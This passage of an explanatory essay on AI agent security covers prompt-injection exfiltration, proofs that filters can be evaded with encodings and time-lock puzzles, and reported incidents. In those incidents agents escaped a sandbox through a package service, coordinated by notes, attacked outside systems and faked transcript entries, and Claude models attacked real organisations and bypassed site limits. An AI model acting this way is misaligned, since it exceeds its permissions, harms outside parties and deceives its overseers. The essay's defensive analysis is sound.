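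The new rule still allows small leaks. An attacker could publish many ordinary pages, wait for the crawler to find them and assign a meaning to each. A hijacked agent could then reveal information by choosing which page to visit, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* explains. With 32 pages, each visit could carry log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The article suggests preventing repeat visits within a session, which would make long messages harder to send. It also warns that developers of new OpenAI products may not know to add the check, as happened with the macOS app.

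Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram can reopen this route because, as PromptArmor points out, they can fetch a link preview as soon as a message appears. If an agent replies there with an attacker's link, the preview request can send data to the attacker before the user clicks anything. In its AgentDojo tests, FIDES blocked outgoing messages that contained untrusted links. That policy would prevent this leak if it also covered the agent's replies.

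ChatGPT users can also turn on Lockdown Mode, a setting that blocks most of these routes. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting limits browsing to saved copies of pages, prevents ChatGPT from fetching images from the web and disables agent mode. Willison (2026) welcomes limits that don't rely on an AI system's judgment, but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI warns that even with Lockdown Mode on, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could cause an incorrect answer.

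### Why an output filter can't recognise every forbidden text

A developer might hope to build a filter that catches harmful text itself as reliably as the address rule catches unknown links. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this is impossible. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts of up to *n* tokens and *P* the subset that the filter permits. They assume that:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
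- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the reader knows.

Under these assumptions, *P* must be either empty or the whole of Σⁿ, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

To see why, suppose that *y* is a forbidden text and *z* is a permitted one. Some reversible code *g* turns *y* into *z*, and the user could have asked the model to apply it to *y*. A reader who knows the code could recover *y* from *z*, so the second assumption makes *z* forbidden. This contradicts the supposition that *z* is permitted.

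The result is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because a code designed to turn one particular forbidden text into a harmless sentence is useless to someone who doesn't already have that text. A real attacker needs a code that works on text they haven't seen, such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a developer could block, though an attacker may find a less conspicuous code.

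Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover a filter that sees both the user's request and the answer. But such a filter would have to work out what the user's encoding instructions do, and Rice's theorem again implies that no algorithm can do this in every case.

A second attack in the paper needs no secret code. The user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. For instance, several ordinary functions could be combined into ransomware, but each would pass a filter that checks one conversation at a time. Even if the model could give only two different answers, a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, like the passcode in the earlier example.

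An attacker who obtains permitted pieces of a forbidden text must still know how to assemble them. For example, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who can put them in the right order already has the text. The risk therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in obtaining the pieces and how much in assembling them.

### Instructions that take too long to find

Ball and colleagues examine filters that screen prompts before the model reads them. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver must compute

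*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, and *n* is the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to start with *r* and square it *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

For example, take *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The slow method starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and ends at 16. The setter knows the primes and computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder when 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is divided by 60 is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a *t* large enough to make the slow method take as long as the setter wants.

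An attacker can use the answer to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random data, so the attacker can substitute it for the random numbers a language model uses to choose its words. The model then writes a prompt that looks innocent. The model that receives this prompt recovers the data from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that has to run much faster than the receiving model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

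The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the data, and that the filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings while it operates. Most importantly, it assumes that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

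The speed limit on the filter is more realistic. Developers want filters that are cheap to run. A filter as capable as the model could replace the model, and developers would also need a way to make sure that the filter was safe.

In a separate theorem on output filters, Ball and colleagues show that for any model, they can construct another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But they also construct the definition of harm, which counts a text as harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. The puzzle would take far too long for any practical filter to solve.

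The theorem has little bearing on a recipe for a poison, which is dangerous because people can read it, since a filter can read it too. It is more relevant to outputs like the business plan, whose harm may be impossible to determine without carrying them out.

Both papers show that, under their assumptions, a filter can't guarantee safety against every possible text, however good its test results are. Neither shows that ordinary filters are useless. Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgement has to be part of the model, while Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls around it. These positions are compatible because access controls don't have to interpret text. If an agent has no permission to make payments, an instruction hidden in a time-lock puzzle can't give it that permission.

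### What training, classifiers and reviewers contribute

Training can make a model less likely to follow planted text, but a model that ignores every planted command can still treat a false statement in the same document as true. Claude Fable 5.1's attack success rate was only 1.0% within 15 attempts, but that figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary summary leaves out something important.

Classifiers can inspect text before or after the model reads it. Anthropic's probes stopped most of the strongest coding attacks on Claude Opus 5, but too many still succeeded to rely on the probes alone. Anthropic recommends inspecting tool results before they reach the model, because once an agent is hijacked, its log may show only a successful, authorised call. A slanted summary would leave even less evidence, since the agent was supposed to write a summary.

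People can judge meaning, but checking a summary properly requires reading the original, which uses up most of the time the agent saved. Reviewing a random sample takes less time. If a reviewer checks one summary in ten and notices every slanted one, an attack on a single summary has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that ten slanted summaries all go unnoticed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting repeated attacks than at preventing one bad decision.

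### Limiting the effects of a wrong judgement

Permissions can't make the invoice function correct, but they can control where it runs and what it can reach. A company can give the coding agent a credential that lets it propose changes but not deploy them. The deployment system can then reject any change that lacks approval from someone other than its author. That rejection is deterministic, but the reviewer may still overlook the missing ownership check.

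If the reviewer overlooks the flaw, the company can still protect customers by configuring the database to return only the logged-in customer's invoices. The flawed function would then find nothing when someone tried another customer's number. This rule has to be in the database or another component outside the generated code, because the agent could repeat the mistake in code it writes.

Limits on generated code can also depend on the user's consent. ChatGPT's Canvas feature lets the model write working apps, and OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that these run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user to consent. In Lockdown Mode, users can't approve network access for code from Canvas. This prevents an app from being used to persuade them to approve a leak, but it also breaks any app that needs live data.

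Advice is harder to confine than code because the person who reads it acts with their own permissions. An employer can bar the CV-reading agent from rejecting candidates or sending offers, but the recruiter can still do both, and may do so after reading a slanted summary. The employer could use software to require the recruiter to open the original CVs before deciding, but the software couldn't make the recruiter read them carefully.

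## Incidents in which agents crossed their limits

An agent can write a slanted summary without exceeding its permissions, but agents have also read, sent or changed things that someone meant to keep out of their reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real products and identifies which of five security principles each attack violated. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow (data reaches only the places the policy allows), tamper resistance (an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base), and designing for human mistakes, such as approving a request without understanding it.

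All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden instruction made the assistant put private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A coding agent made its own files public | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | The agent sent secrets to an outside server | Least privilege |
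| Cursor | A work ticket made a code editor leak secrets | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | An allowed command leaked secrets | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded an agent to run a harmful command | Least privilege, human mistakes |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to the theft of a user's login | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output took control of a command-line window | Complete mediation |
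| ChatGPT memory | Planted memories leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | A coding agent changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| ChatGPT Operator | A browsing agent copied personal details to an attacker's page | Human mistakes |

Six attacks broke least privilege, three broke complete mediation, two involved tampering, and two involved human mistakes. The paper's written descriptions differ slightly from its table. For example, they also list least privilege as broken in the ChatGPT attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance as broken in the Cursor attack.

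The Amp attack is the hardest case for fixed rules. Amp kept a list of commands that could run without approval, and a planted instruction could make the agent add commands to that list. The software could then run the attacker's command even if it applied the list correctly.

This kind of analysis can show that an attack depended on a particular gap and suggest how to close it. Nobody rebuilt the eleven products and attacked them again, so the analysis can't show how many attacks the fix would stop. It also leaves out products that broke the same principles without any known harm. The sample is narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper lists among its affiliations. Every attack broke secure information flow, so that label doesn't help explain why some products failed differently from others.

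Some of the suggested fixes would also make the products less useful. One of the paper's fixes would stop an agent from pasting text from a web page into a command line without the user's consent, but by the paper's own account this would restrict the agent and burden the user with security decisions.

### The package service at OpenAI

All eleven attacks involved an outside attacker, but in mid-2026, agents at OpenAI got past their network limits without one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran its agents in separate sandboxes. Many had no internet access, and most agents had no permitted way to contact one another. Agents often need packages (ready-made pieces of software), so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact Artifactory, a commercial package service that it hosted internally and that could download packages from the internet.

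The network limit blocked the direct route but left an indirect one:

sandbox → package service → internet

Agents found a way to make the service send other requests for them. They also left notes in it for agents in other sandboxes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the package service |
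| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents causes the service to fail |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service with tighter access controls, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 13 July | Agents regain administrator access to the package service through a different flaw |
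| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mainly covers 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to Redwood Research, whose researcher worked with METR.

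The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. METR found that agents usually started looking for ways to cheat because their task was impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they found them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

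The agents also attacked an application hosted on Modal, a cloud platform. Fortune (2026) reports that a Modal customer had left the application open to the public without protection, and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. Once an agent escapes its sandbox, the safety of outsiders depends on how they have configured their own systems.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they acknowledge are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. They didn't verify OpenAI's account of the earlier training incidents or the later attack on its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) provides separate evidence of the break-in. Hugging Face detected it with its own monitoring and recorded more than 17,000 events.

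### Warnings, monitors and altered records

An internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the failure of the package service in July didn't know how significant the messages were. They treated the failure as a security incident, closed a known route to administrator access and removed exposed credentials, but didn't recognise that containment had failed.

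For these tests, OpenAI also hadn't turned on its monitors, which are models that read an agent's written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour. When OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a separate test built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Both results support using learned defences alongside a sandbox, although OpenAI had improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident.

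Monitoring depends on accurate records, and the agents had started to interfere with them. METR found that they could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false entries of this kind, all on a small scale. The guarantee in Conflux assumes that the action that runs is the one that passed the check. Monitoring through a log relies on the same assumption, so the agent must not have access to the software that writes the log.

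### Anthropic's open test machines

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In these tests, Claude was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

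The three models behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
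- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising that the target was real.

Claude's prompt said it had no internet access, but no software enforced this, so none of these models had to break out of a sandbox. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the permitted effects *T* included nothing on the internet, while the possible effects *E* included attacks on any computer Claude could reach.

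The first search missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After finding it, the company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The open connections had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months, though a single attempt to contact an outside server would have revealed them.

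Anthropic also changed its view of the models' part in the incidents. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run, giving it clearer signs that the internet was real. It usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes the planned isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

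Monitors had mixed results in tests. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Claude's argument that the environment was simulated. Auto mode's classifier avoids this error because it never sees the agent's explanations. A block on outside connections would have worked regardless of what Claude concluded about the environment.

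### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

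IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. A rule that allowed Claude to visit the website would have prevented this only if it also restricted what Claude could submit there.

The shortened links suggest a different gap, because a rule that checks only the address in a request can miss where a short link leads. Anthropic withheld most details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the websites, so it isn't clear which checks failed. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a much simpler rule than trying to list every harmful form or link.

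### Missing rules, wrong settings and broken mechanisms

These incidents involved failures that need different remedies:

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had made the rule | Agents could leave notes for each other in the package service | Give each agent separate storage |
| The settings didn't match the rule | Anthropic's test machines could reach the internet | Try an outside connection before each run |
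| The mechanism had a flaw | Agents made the package service send requests for them | Add another barrier between the service and the internet |

The message board at OpenAI belongs in the first row because agents could create it with only the access they needed to install packages. METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated, but the service had no rule requiring it. By contrast, OpenAI says that agents gained internet access by combining several previously unknown flaws to get past the restrictions.

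The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested models without telling them to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. An instruction might have helped, but only software could have guaranteed that the models stayed offline.

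Wrong settings should be the easiest of these problems to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that Claude has no access. Claude can still follow that instruction if the network settings are wrong, whereas the false claim would give it a reason to think that a real website is simulated.

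### The objection that capable models will get out

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still found a way around it. This incident supports the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes that objection seriously and cites Green (2026), *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, an essay in which a cryptographer assesses other people's arguments about containment.

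Rules have to cover every harmful route, because an agent needs only one that they miss. More capable models are harder to restrict because they can examine more routes and combine flaws that would be harmless separately. Thousands of runs also give an agent many more chances to find a gap. Anthropic had already observed in May that its more capable models were better at getting around restrictions in ways that nobody had thought to forbid.

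Virtual machines may not be enough to contain an agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits on a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain such a model. Even display support added code that an agent could attack. The test used a model specialised in cybersecurity and an off-the-shelf virtual machine. A stripped-down virtual machine might do better.

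Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox tools and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigured settings that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is encouraging, but most of those models may have had little reason to try to escape. The tests of hardened containers described earlier, in which no agent escaped, are more direct evidence that containment can work.

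### The reply, and the rebuilt package service

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that these failures show poor implementation, not that containment is impossible. It argues that explicit rules have three advantages over relying on a model's behaviour: people can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it, analyse the rules without waiting for an attack, and tighten them without losing earlier protection.

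The incidents support fairly well the claim that permission failures are easier to explain than model behavior. OpenAI identified the service that its network limit didn't cover, and Anthropic traced its four incidents to open internet connections. The models' behavior was much harder to explain. Within six weeks, Anthropic changed its account of what Claude had believed, and it couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

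Analysis could have helped OpenAI only if it had covered more than the sandbox's own connections. Suppose engineers draw an arrow from one component to another whenever the first can cause the second to receive data or requests. The only arrow from the sandbox to another system leads to the package service, but paths continue from there to the internet and to every other sandbox that uses the service. With 1,200 agents, one shared service links 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs of agents.

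The drawing would show which paths to investigate. Engineers would also have to verify the service's own checks to show that no agent could use those paths. That is difficult for a large commercial product, and the unknown flaws were in that software.

The claim about tightening is true as long as the policy's terms keep the same meaning and the software enforces both the old and the new version correctly.

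OpenAI's rebuilt service shows how little this may achieve in practice. The company revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access on 8 July, but agents were back on the internet that day and regained administrator access five days later. This doesn't contradict the claim, which covers requests rather than outcomes. OpenAI could block one way to become an administrator while another remained. The claim also assumes that the software enforces the rules correctly, and the flaws meant that it didn't.

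It wasn't a complete test of the reply either, because OpenAI didn't yet understand that it had a containment problem. A stricter response would have cut the service off from the internet, so that a flaw in the service alone could not have given the agents internet access. But the agents could then have installed only packages that the service had already stored.

### Shared services that agents need

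*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that containment is especially hard when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Developers can often run a cybersecurity test without these services by putting the necessary packages in each sandbox beforehand, though this takes some storage, and some tasks fail because a package is missing. Anthropic's guidance for outside testers allows only one outside connection by default, to the model itself, and keeps the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also retired some shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

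OpenAI now aims to build its networks so that breaking into one supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. A second barrier helps most if its weaknesses are unrelated to those of the first. Even then, agents that can combine several unknown flaws may eventually get through both, but the delay still helps if someone is watching. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

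Anthropic also recommends having the model under test look for ways out of its sandbox before the evaluation starts, ideally inside a second sandbox and without internet access. People can then close any unexpected routes it finds. A failed search doesn't prove that no route exists, and the model might search less persistently than it would when stuck on an impossible task.

Many ordinary agents need shared services to do their jobs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green points out that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role as the package service. A hijacked agent could leave an instruction there that hijacks the next agent to read it, and so on. The instruction would then be a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers, and it could spread without any agent leaving its own sandbox.

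A network limit wouldn't stop such a worm if every message went through an approved service. Data-flow labels could mark messages from other agents as untrusted and keep them from triggering consequential actions, including sending more messages. But an office agent often has to act on a colleague's message, which the colleague may well have used an agent to write.
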